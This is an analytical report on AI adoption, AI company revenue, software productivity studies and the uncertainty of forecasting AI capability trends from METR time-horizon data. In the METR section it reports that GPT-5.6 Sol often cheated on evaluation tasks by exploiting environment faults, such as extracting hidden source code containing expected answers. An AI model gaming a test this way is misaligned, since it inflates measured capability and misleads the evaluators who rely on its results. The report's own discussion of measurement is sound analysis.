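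Someone who joins the two series gets a sudden leap.

| Comparison | Change | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, September 2023 to September 2025 | 3.7% to 10% | 1.6× | 17 months |
| Both questions joined, September to December 2025 | 10% to 18% | about 10× | 3.5 months |
| New question, December 2025 to August 2026 | 18% to 22% | 1.35× | 28 months |

Some of the rise in late 2025 was probably real. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share grew 68% in the year to September 2025. Three more months at that rate would have taken it from 10% to about 11.4%, so the new wording probably accounts for most of the remaining 6.6 points.

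Without the false jump, percentage growth has slowed from 68% a year to about 35%. Rounding makes the second figure uncertain, but it is unlikely to be above 50%. In percentage points, growth has been closer to steady. The original measure rose about four points in its last year, and the new measure is rising about six points a year, but from a higher starting level because it counts more kinds of use.

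The Census share also looks low beside the surveys of workers, partly because a café with five employees counts as much as a company with 50,000, and large companies are more likely to use AI. Allen cites another survey, of senior business leaders, which implies that in November 2025, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Managers may also not know that staff are using a chatbot on their own initiative, or may not report it.

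### ChatGPT's weekly users

The longest public record of worldwide AI use is OpenAI's own count of weekly ChatGPT users. The company announces round numbers at irregular intervals, and outsiders can't check them.

| Month | Weekly users | Growth since the previous row, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | – |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 2.5× |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 4× |
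| August 2025 | 700 million | 3.1× |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 1.7× |

User growth sped up in late 2024 and has slowed since. The number of new users also fell, from 300 million in the six months to August 2025 to 200 million in the next six. If the number of users had kept doubling every six months, as it did in late 2024, it would have reached 1.6 billion by February 2026.

Slower percentage growth is normal for a product that is becoming common. The share of people who have adopted something typically follows an S-curve, with a growth rate of

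r · (1 − Y/M),

where Y is the number of users, M the eventual maximum and r the growth rate at the very beginning. The rate falls from the start, and by the time half of the eventual users have joined, it is half of r. A slowdown therefore doesn't show that people are losing interest. Some may also have chosen a rival such as Google's Gemini, which would slow ChatGPT's growth but not the spread of AI.

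User counts also don't measure how much each person uses the product. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies doesn't follow an S-curve when intensity of use is included. The number of people with electricity levels off when every home is connected, but people can keep buying appliances. AI use could likewise keep growing fast after the number of users levels off, particularly if people give agents long tasks instead of asking single questions.

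### Is AI a "normal technology"?

The gap between wide use and deep use is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve within months. But a hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to test it on its own patients, train its staff, change its procedures, decide who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy regulators. A better model doesn't remove these steps, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did.

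They also doubt that AI is spreading unusually fast. Comparing the share of people who use generative AI with the share who used PCs leaves out price and hours of use. A PC cost thousands of dollars, so people who bought one probably meant to use it a lot, while a chatbot costs nothing to try. They argue that generative AI may even have spread more slowly when measured by hours. This has some support from Bick and colleagues' own estimate that workers used generative AI in only 1% to 7% of all working hours in late 2024, though they don't give a matching figure for early PCs.

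Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and programmers have started using chatbots without waiting for their organisations to adapt. The surveys support this. At the end of 2025, about 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, but only 18% of firms said they used AI. However, a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion hasn't changed how the hospital works, and the factories David studied gained most from reorganising.

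Another reply is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can do part of the adapting itself. A capable AI system could read a company's manuals, write the software that connects it to existing records and take over a job as it is, the way a new employee does. The company would then need far less reorganisation. This would undermine the comparison with electricity, but only if the system is reliable enough to work with little supervision. Employers would still have to find out which tasks they could trust it with, which takes time where mistakes have serious consequences, however quickly the system learns.

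The most serious challenge to the essay's wider conclusions is that AI companies can adopt AI themselves without waiting for other industries. They have expert staff, full access to the models and a strong reason to reorganise quickly. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads part of the company's research. If this use of AI makes models improve much faster, AI could become far more capable while most hospitals and factories have barely changed. Slow diffusion would then delay many of the benefits without preventing the risks that come from greater capability.

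This concerns a handful of unusual companies, so it doesn't refute the claim that organisations adapt slowly. But it does show that the speed of diffusion depends partly on how capable AI becomes, which Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025, they and several authors from the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became much more capable, and that a system able to do nearly everything people can do would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagree mainly over how likely that is.

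## Measuring effects on revenue, output and jobs

More than half of working-age Americans use generative AI, but the number of users doesn't measure its impact. Someone who uses AI to draft reports twice as fast may write more reports, serve another customer or go home early, and a survey of AI use would count that person the same way in each case. To measure impact, researchers have to find a change in what people produce, earn or buy, and show that AI caused it.

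| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI company revenue | What customers pay for AI | Shows spending, not what the buyer gains |
| Output per worker | What people finish with AI | Studies count tasks or code, whatever their worth |
| Company profits | The gain an adopting firm keeps | Misses gains that competition passes on to customers |
| Employment | Effects on people's jobs | Interest rates and past hiring also move it |
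| National productivity | Output per hour in the whole economy | Slow, noisy and open to every other influence |

The measures at the top respond within weeks but are only distantly connected to any effect on society. Those at the bottom cover nearly everyone, but many things besides AI affect them.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Companies that spend more on AI are probably getting something more useful, and competition from free models tends to keep prices below what the service is worth to them.

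Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because the company is selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and amended it a week later. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the two latest quarters from the amended filing. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2025, Finance.ua's *Дохід Anthropic сягнув 17 мільярдів доларів перед IPO* (2026) gives the third quarter of that year, and company documents described by Fortune (2026) give the first quarter of 2026. The second quarter of 2025 is calculated from the yearly growth of 1,368% reported in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

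| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Growth since the previous row, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of 2025 | $0.38 billion | – | – |
| Second of 2025 | $0.79 billion | – | 19× |
| Third of 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | 10× |
| First of 2026 | $4.73 billion | 12.6× | 11× |
| Second of 2026 | $11.56 billion | 14.7× | 36× |
| Third of 2026 | $16.96 billion | 12.1× | 4.6× |

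Growth in the third column looks almost steady because comparing with the year before averages it over four quarters. In the last column, growth surged in the spring of 2026 and then fell to the slowest rate in the table.

Most of the growth came from Anthropic's existing customers, whose heavier use doesn't show up in user counts. They were spending about nine times as much as a year before, while total revenue grew about twelvefold, so they probably account for around three-quarters of the growth.

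Annual growth rates extrapolated from short periods vary widely. *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports an analyst's estimates that the company's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Continued for a year, the first rate would multiply revenue nearly 2,000-fold and the second 1.6-fold. Usage-based charges made up 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so a quiet summer affects revenue immediately.

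People also misquote yearly rates as quarterly growth. InterCapital (2026) reports Anthropic's chief executive as saying that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Todd gives nearly the same number, 81×, as an annualised rate. Since 3⁴ = 81, a company growing at that rate triples its revenue each quarter, which fits the revenue table.

OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the same total to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The losses reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits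 $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) are consistent with that total. A second-quarter operating loss of $10.1 billion at a margin of −150% implies revenue of $6.7 billion, and a 50% increase brings that to $10 billion. The reported losses also mean that OpenAI spent about $2.09 per dollar of revenue, so some of the demand may depend on prices that don't cover costs.

### Faster growth or a shift in shares?

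The figures available for a longer comparison are *run rates*, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives Anthropic's own disclosure of about $71 billion at the end of September 2026, and InterCapital compiled the earlier values. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its finance chief, and its latest figure comes from press reports, including EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

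| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together | Growth of the total, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion | – |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion | $29 billion | 4.1× |
| End of September 2026 | $50 billion | $71 billion | $121 billion | 6.7× |

The total clearly grew faster in 2026. But a total can speed up even if none of its parts do. Its growth factor over a year is

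G = s₁ · g₁ + s₂ · g₂,

where g₁ and g₂ are the two companies' growth factors and s₁ and s₂ their shares at the start. As the faster company's share rises, G moves towards that company's growth factor. Todd raised this possibility in the spring, when he put OpenAI's growth at 3–4× a year and Anthropic's at 10×.

If each company had repeated its 2025 growth (3.3× for OpenAI and 9× for Anthropic), OpenAI would have reached $49 billion and Anthropic $47 billion by the end of September 2026. Their combined total of $96 billion would have been growing 4.9× a year, up from 4.1×, even though neither company had sped up. On a logarithmic scale, the shift in shares therefore explains roughly a third of the actual increase from 4.1× to 6.7×.

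The rest is a real speed-up, and all of it happened at Anthropic in the first five months of the year. OpenAI's actual figure is within a billion dollars of the projection. Anthropic's run rate reached $47 billion in late May, four months ahead of the projection. From then until the end of September it grew only about 3.4× a year, the same as OpenAI's. In October it rose 14% to $81 billion, a pace of 4.9× a year, while OpenAI's stayed at about $50 billion through October and November. Todd had asked whether Anthropic would keep growing 10× a year after overtaking OpenAI or slow to the pace of the field, and its growth has slowed since May.

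Accounting could change these results. Fortune and The Straits Times warn that the two companies may not calculate revenue in the same way. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the comparison depends on whether each company counts the customer's full payment or only its own share. Blake reports that OpenAI's run rate went from about $70 billion to $50 billion partly because of a different accounting treatment. With the $70 billion figure, OpenAI's growth would seem to have sped up from 3.3× a year to 5.3×.

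Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is nearing saturation. Hindustan Times reports that large customers such as Meta and Microsoft have been pushing their staff towards in-house tools. One slower quarter isn't enough to tell whether the slowdown is temporary or demand is reaching its limit.

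### From lines of code to software people use

Software is a good field for measuring AI's effects beyond revenue from AI sales, because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of each step of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week of the previous year, because developers who seemed not to use AI at the time might have been using it privately.

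The study followed three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. *Commits*, the bundles of changes that developers save, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with the second generation added and 180% with all three. The effect shrinks at each later stage of development, as measured by *pull requests*, which ask colleagues to accept a set of changes, *repositories*, which each hold one project, and *releases*, which are finished versions for users.

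| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, by the formula below | All tools, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3× | (starting value) | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 1.51× | 1.54× | 3.9× |
| Commits | 1.36× | 1.30× | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 1.11× | 1.19× | 2.5× |
| Repositories worked on | 1.14× | 1.13× | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.10× | 1.09× | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. More code doesn't help much if nobody has time to check it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra output from one stage replaces very little human effort at the next, and an output elasticity of 0.75 for the earlier stage. In the standard form of such a model, if one stage grows by a factor x and people work as much as before, the next stage grows by

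y = (0.75 · x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Applying this formula five times to a 3.3-fold rise in code gives a 9.1% rise in releases, close to the measured 10%. Even an infinite rise in code would increase releases by only about 9.5%, so a tool that only writes code, however fast, adds little finished software. Agents did better, probably because they also help with the later stages. The second generation of agents alone raised releases by 20%.

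These results are observational, and developers may adopt a tool just before a busy period. People who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, also made 23% more commits in the long run. That is far below the 109% increase for the second generation of AI tools, but it suggests that some of the measured gain isn't due to AI.

Total activity on GitHub sped up. The numbers of merged pull requests and new repositories had grown roughly linearly since 2019, then began rising much faster in early 2025, and the change was larger for pull requests. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. But people didn't use new apps more. Ratings of new iPhone apps and downloads of new Android apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell.

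Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps aren't giving consumers better choices either, because the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The evidence doesn't quite support that. If the number of new apps per month rose from 40,000 to 100,000 and those shares held, the number with at least ten ratings rose from 8,400 to 14,000. Some people may well have found an app that suits them better, even though total use didn't rise. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

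### One company's order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company. In June 2025, its technology chief ordered engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limits on AI use, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

The company's records cover 802 developers. Among the 564 who were active in at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. He and colleagues then compared developers with coworkers in the same month to control for changes that affected everyone, such as company-wide reorganisations. Their main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46×. Two stricter methods gave only about 1.15× and 1.2×, neither clearly different from no effect,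 though these methods probably understate a gain that grows with use.

The developers don't seem to have gamed the target. Pull requests became larger, and more of them added features or fixed faults. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. But the number of pull requests per human reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. None of these checks measures what the added code was worth, as He and colleagues point out.

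Their data also show that revenue can grow faster than impact. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold, so the cost per pull request rose about twelvefold. Anthropic's revenue would reflect the twentyfold increase. Hindustan Times reports that many companies have since begun to monitor their AI spending and set limits for their engineers, after a brief craze for using as many tokens as possible.

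Randomised experiments would give cleaner estimates of output per worker, but they are becoming harder to run. METR considers its own newer results unreliable because more developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. It also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it can't measure time accurately when someone runs several agents at once. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did a year earlier, but has no good estimate of how much more.

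### Profits and jobs

If a company gains from AI, the gains should eventually appear in its accounts. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, cited by Baily and colleagues, more than 80% of firms using generative AI reported no tangible effect on company-wide operating profit. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the share reporting any effect was 37%, the same as a year before. That 37% isn't comparable with the under 20% implied by the first survey, because it includes any effect at all, not just a tangible one.

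The flat 37% is evidence against a broad acceleration in profits, though not strong evidence. It counts firms, so it would stay the same if those firms' gains tripled. Competition can also keep gains from appearing in profits. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by 10% and passes all the savings on through lower prices, customers benefit but no firm reports higher profits.

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the "Canaries" study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. Their August 2026 update found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The finding applies only to workers early in their careers, and the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

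An employment gap between two groups of workers doesn't show how many jobs AI removed, because the gap also widens when employment in the comparison group grows. It may also have causes other than AI. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and both would affect young programmers first. AI would be the more likely explanation if the gap were larger at firms that use AI more, appeared in exposed jobs outside technology, and opened only after AI tools became useful.

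If AI writes most of the code and experienced staff have to review it, a company may need reviewers more than beginners. A study by He and colleagues found this shortage of reviewers, but it wasn't designed to measure hiring. AI companies are still adding staff. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026. Its yearly revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, but mostly because demand soared, so the increase doesn't measure how much AI helps each worker.

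### National productivity and the J-curve

The broadest measure is labour productivity, the value of a country's output divided by the hours people work. AI's share of the economy is still too small to stand out in productivity figures. The two companies' combined run rate of $121 billion, some of it from customers abroad, is about 0.4% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. Building data centres adds to output directly, but this is spending on AI rather than a gain from using it.

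Baily and colleagues distinguish technologies that raise the level of productivity from those that raise its growth for longer. The light bulb helped people see their work better and have fewer accidents, but the gains stopped growing once every workplace had one. If AI were similar and raised output per hour by 5% over ten years, productivity growth would be about half a percentage point a year higher during that decade, then return to its old rate. Quarterly figures move by more than that for many reasons, so economists would need years of data to detect the increase, and a good year or two wouldn't prove that AI was responsible. For a lasting rise in growth, AI would have to keep leading to further inventions, as the electric motor did, or make research itself more efficient, as the microscope did. Baily and colleagues think generative AI does both, but they base this on the nature of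 the technology and early signs of use, not on productivity statistics.

Economists have also proposed a reason why real gains may stay hidden at first. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call it the *productivity J-curve*, because measured productivity dips before it rises. A company that adopts a new technology has to redesign jobs, train staff and write new software. This work is an investment, but statisticians record much of it only as a cost. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it moves five of them to reorganising the work around AI. Its measured output falls to 95 units, although those five are also building something of value. Two years later the new methods are in place, all 100 workers are back at their old tasks and the company produces 110 units. Measured productivity is too low at first because the statistics leave out the investment.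 It then grows too fast because they leave out the earlier investment's contribution to the gain.

People can use the J-curve to excuse any lack of results, because we would see a flat line today whether or not gains were coming. Several observations would help distinguish the two cases.

- Companies in the dip should be spending unusual amounts of staff time on training and reorganisation. If they have only bought subscriptions, they are making no hidden investment.
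- Companies that reorganised early should by now produce more per hour than similar companies that started later.
- Gains should be larger where there is less old structure to replace.
- The explanation should come with a date. If output per hour is no higher among early adopters several years after they finished reorganising, it has failed.

He and colleagues have some evidence on the third point. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code projects that the company had started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the second figure wasn't statistically significant. Owners of early electric factories similarly gained most in new buildings. But the newer code projects also used more modern programming languages, which may explain some of the difference. The company's output rose from the start, without the dip that a J-curve predicts, and it was measured in pull requests rather than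 sales. The evidence for a J-curve in AI is therefore suggestive at most.

### Altman's claim about value

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature", and gave this as the reason to expect investment to keep growing exponentially. If value grows super-exponentially, each equal step in intelligence multiplies it by a larger factor than the last.

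Altman's claim can be roughly tested by using the ECI to measure intelligence and AI revenue to measure value. The public ECI frontier has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.1× in 2025, at an annual rate of 6.7× in the first nine months of 2026, and at an annual rate of 4.8× between the second and third quarters of that year. For each ten-point rise in the ECI, revenue therefore grew by a factor of about 2.7, then 3.8, then 3.0. Part of the increase in this factor came from Anthropic's growing share of revenue, and the factor then fell, so an ordinary exponential fits revenue about as well as Altman's stronger claim does.

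The test has serious weaknesses. The ECI has no natural unit, so another scale could give a different answer. Revenue would have grown even if models had stopped improving in 2025, because more people were learning to use them. A better test would compare what the same customers will pay for a weaker and a stronger model at the same time, so that their experience with AI is equal in both cases.

His conclusion about investment doesn't need the stronger claim. Altman's first observation, as eWeek summarises it, is that a model's intelligence follows the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. If intelligence is I = ln R, where R stands for resources, and value is exponential in intelligence, then

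V = e^(a·I) = R^a.

When a is above 1, value grows faster than resources and larger investments can keep paying off. For Anthropic, revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, while compute and infrastructure expenses were 4.3 times as high, which gives a = ln 13 / ln 4.3 ≈ 1.8. This estimate is too high for AI as a whole if Anthropic took some of that revenue from rivals. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second.

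The software studies give less support to Altman's claim so far. A 17-fold increase in code led to 30% more releases and no visible increase in use. But the best argument for his claim comes from the same model. As long as people have to do part of the work at every stage, speeding up the first stage without limit adds less than 10% to releases. If AI doubled the speed of all the work at every stage, including the part people do now, releases would double. Most of the value could then arrive with the last few improvements in capability, when models can review and release software as well as write it. Repeating Demirer and colleagues' study with later models would show whether releases and use have started to catch up with code.

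## Forecasting the next one to two years from past trends

People often use past growth rates to predict where AI will be in a year or two. These predictions can be far off even when the long-term trend holds, because nobody knows the trend's exact slope and because new events cause deviations from it. Over a short period, these deviations can matter more than the trend itself.

### Uncertainty about the slope

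Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to the logarithm of some measure, using n models released at even intervals over T years. If the models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the fitted slope is about

σ√12 / (T√n).

The √12 appears because dates spread evenly over T years have a variance of T²/12. Halving the window halves T and, if developers release models at a steady rate, also halves n, so the standard error becomes 2 × √2, or about 2.8, times as large.

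In the invented example below, developers release four models a year, the models typically fall half a doubling above or below the trend line, and the true pace is three doublings a year. The last column shows a range of two standard errors on either side.

| Window | Models | Standard error, in doublings a year | Likely range of the fitted pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 16 | 0.11 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
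| 2 years | 8 | 0.31 | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| 1 year | 4 | 0.87 | 1.3 to 4.7 |

With one year of data, a steady pace can look as if it has halved or risen by half. A longer window gives a more precise slope, but if the pace changed two years ago, most of the added data measure the old pace. METR's doubling times show the same problem. METR reports 131 days for models released since 2023, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161, and 89 days for models released since 2024, with no interval.

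### Shocks that accumulate

The slope formula assumes that each deviation from the line is temporary. In practice, a breakthrough that makes this year's models unusually good also gives next year's models a better starting point. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built this into a model of how the cost of a technology falls. The logarithm of the cost, y, changes each year by a fixed trend μ plus a random shock n:

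yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of σ, the forecast error has a variance of

σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from new shocks, which add up year by year. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further the forecaster extends it. When m is small, uncertainty about σ also widens the error.

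The expected change over τ years is μτ, but the typical sum of the shocks grows only as σ√τ. The shocks therefore outweigh the expected change when τ is less than (σ/μ)². This threshold varies widely between technologies in Farmer and Lafond's estimates.

| Technology | Yearly fall in the logarithm of cost | Yearly shock, σ | Shocks outweigh the trend for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 3 months |
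| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 12 months |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 27 months |

For solar modules, a one-year forecast based on 33 years of past changes has an expected price fall of 0.10 and a typical error of 0.15, so the price may well rise instead. Over ten years, the expected fall is 1.0 and the typical error is 0.54. The ten-year forecast is much more likely to get the direction right, but it predicts the price less precisely because its typical error is 3.6 times as large.

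Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using only the previous six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of fast improvement tended to follow one another. After correcting for this, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, even though prices had fallen about 10% a year since 1980.

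Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows of past data gave better forecasts, which suggests that most technologies in their sample had fairly stable trends. Stability is less certain for AI, given the apparent speed-up in 2024. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so short-term forecasts of AI may be less reliable than its steep trends suggest. This evidence is indirect, since the study covered unit costs rather than capabilities.

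Forecasting from inputs instead of time trends may not improve accuracy much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares time trends with experience curves, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Their forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, and experience curves were only slightly better. An analyst who forecasts capability from planned data centres would still have to guess how much capability each unit of compute will yield.

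### One starting point and three forecasts

METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was a time horizon of 320 minutes. With a doubling time of D days, the horizon after t days is

320 · 2^(t/D) minutes.

| Doubling time | Models used | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 10 hours | 19.4 hours | 70 hours |
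| 131 days | Since 2023 | 14 hours | 36.8 hours | 254 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 22 hours | 91.5 hours | 1,571 hours |

The fastest and slowest forecasts differ by a factor of 4.7 after one year and by a factor of 22 after two years. The starting point is almost as uncertain as the one-year forecast, because the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3.

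Claude Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later, was the first new model to compare with the forecasts. The slow trend implied a horizon of 6.9 hours by then and the fast one 9.4. In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated 11 hours 59 minutes, above both. But when it left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the slow trend. Most of the difference came from four RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time and Opus 4.5 no more than half the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

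In June, the result depended on how METR treated cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
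| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | – |

By late June, the slow trend implied 11.4 hours and the fast trend 28 hours. The result under METR's usual rule almost exactly matches the slow trend, while the other two results are far above the fast one. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. GPT-5.6 Sol also may not have been the most capable model, since METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring. Without reliable measurements above 16 hours, nobody can tell which of the one-year forecasts for November 2026 was closest.

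### The S-curve dispute

All three forecasts assume that the horizon keeps growing exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a slowdown equally well. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons, in minutes, of METR's 15 frontier models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's turning point, after which each month adds fewer minutes than the last, was 6 June 2025.

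An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The ceiling should therefore be roughly 200 minutes.

METR's later results soon passed that level. Claude Opus 4.5 came out within a week of the last model in the fit and scored 289 minutes on the same version of the tasks. The lower end of its interval was 110 minutes, so this result alone didn't refute the curve. The 12-hour result for Claude Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the curve. METR's March analysis could not rule out that errors in the estimated task lengths had inflated that figure by up to 60%, but even a reduction of that size would leave 4.8 hours.

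The S-curve failed despite fitting past data very closely. Its typical error was about five minutes, even though METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone ran from 75 to 350 minutes. METR also fits the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, so a five-minute error counted the same for a model with a horizon of seconds as for one with a horizon of hours. As a result, the early models, which show the longest stretch of exponential growth, hardly affect the curve.

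Their second model multiplies the base model's capability by a factor for reasoning, and each part follows its own S-curve. The fitted turning points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues find that the model's projections stay close to METR's original exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flatten. METR has no robust measurements from that period, so the flattening remains untested. However, the result for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that both the model's projections and METR's trend were too low before then. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5's original 137 minutes gives 4.3 hours by February 2026. Starting from its revised 214 minutes gives 6.8 hours, close to the result without public tasks.

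METR's main objection to S-curves is that, when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The later results rule out a ceiling near 200 minutes but, for the same reason, can't rule out one at 200 hours.

Ge and colleagues' more lasting point is that several technologies that each rise and level off can together produce what looks like exponential progress for years, provided that new ones keep arriving. If AI progress works this way, extending the trend means predicting another advance on the scale of reasoning models. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. The title of the later conference version, *Position* (2026), is less cautious, replacing the original question with the statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

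### Other causes of error

The slope formula assumes evenly spaced models, but ten of the fifteen in Ge and colleagues' data came out in the last 18 months of a series lasting nearly seven years, so the few early models strongly influence the long-run slope. New measurements also arrive irregularly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluation reports from 2025 and two from 2026, as of late November. METR's tracker of time horizons covers more models but omits some well-known ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and METR warns against treating it as complete.

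Benchmarks also become too easy for new models. By February 2026, METR (2026) considered even its expanded set of about 230 tasks nearly saturated. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 that take people at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the length of the rest. Its analysis suggests 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to be shorter than estimated, which makes the best models look better than they are.

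Horizon estimates also depend on the curve fitted to the data. METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results, because the fitted curve dropped more steeply without the failures on easy tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. An error of that size equals about 55 days of progress at an 89-day doubling time, so it can easily make one or two quarters look unusually fast or slow.

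Decisions by a few companies can have a larger effect. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). At an 89-day doubling time, a two-week delay lowers the horizon by only about 10%. But *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes a decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If a record-setting model is released three months late, the public frontier is one doubling behind the forecast for those three months, even though the model already exists. With so few companies at the frontier, one company's delay doesn't average out against the others' progress.

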